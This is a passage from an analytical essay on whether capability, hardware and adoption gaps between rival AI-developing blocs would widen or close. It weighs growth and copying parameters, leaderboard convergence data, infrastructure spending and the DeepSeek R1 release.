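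Some RAND researchers worry more about how countries will act if they expect a runaway winner. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that an all-out race driven by this expectation would endanger the United States. In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), an interview about the paper, Frelinger adds that fears about the future could make countries behave unpredictably. The simulation's headline share of hundredfold gaps could feed such fears if people read it as a probability.

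### Which regime is the real world in?

The most important thing to measure is *a*. For small gaps, we can estimate it from the earlier growth equation by multiplying the growth rate of technology by *p* − 1 and subtracting the rate of copying. If software doubles every six months and *p* is 1.1, *a* is 0.14 before copying. Gan's rate of 10.6% a month is about 1.3 a year, which would make *a* strongly negative, though the comparison is rough because Gan measures capability on a different scale. Even Sytsma's lowest value of *a*, −0.30, implies that a gap takes more than two years to halve. Kokotajlo and Davidson disagree about whether copying would speed up along with research, which amounts to disagreeing about whether *a* is positive or negative.

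Current data suggest a negative value. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, found that AI developers improve more in the categories where they lag their competitors, and that the top of the rankings has become more crowded. Some of this catching up could be chance, since a developer with an unluckily low score will usually do better next time. The data also cover companies whose research still depends on people. A better future test would be whether the developers that automate the most research start to pull away from the others.

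If developers with more users improve faster than equally well-funded developers with fewer, that would be evidence for *β*. Open-weight models are only a short time behind the leading models, which suggests that this effect is modest so far or that copying offsets it. To estimate *ρ*, researchers could measure how much a bloc's use of AI rises when its models improve relative to its rival's.

For hardware, the outcome depends on how much of its extra income a leader invests and how soon others can match it. Sytsma's range for *μ* corresponds to a bloc spending 0.3% to 10% of its output on AI infrastructure each year. Worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure was about $410 billion a year in late 2025, or 0.4% of world output. If the technology and hardware gaps would each close at 20% a year on their own, the reinvestment loop needs spending of at least 3.3% of output to work, even with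 the strongest learning in his range. It could work at today's level of spending only if one of the gaps hardly closed on its own. New data centres take roughly one to five and a half years to build and chip factories two and a half to six and a half, so a follower with enough money could respond within a few years.

Sytsma's best reply to the evidence of convergence is that most of it concerns models. The R1 model, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, seemed to match the best American models at a fraction of the cost. R1 narrowed the gap in technology, but it didn't give China more chips or make its businesses use more AI. Model rankings can't show whether the gaps in chips and business use are closing too.
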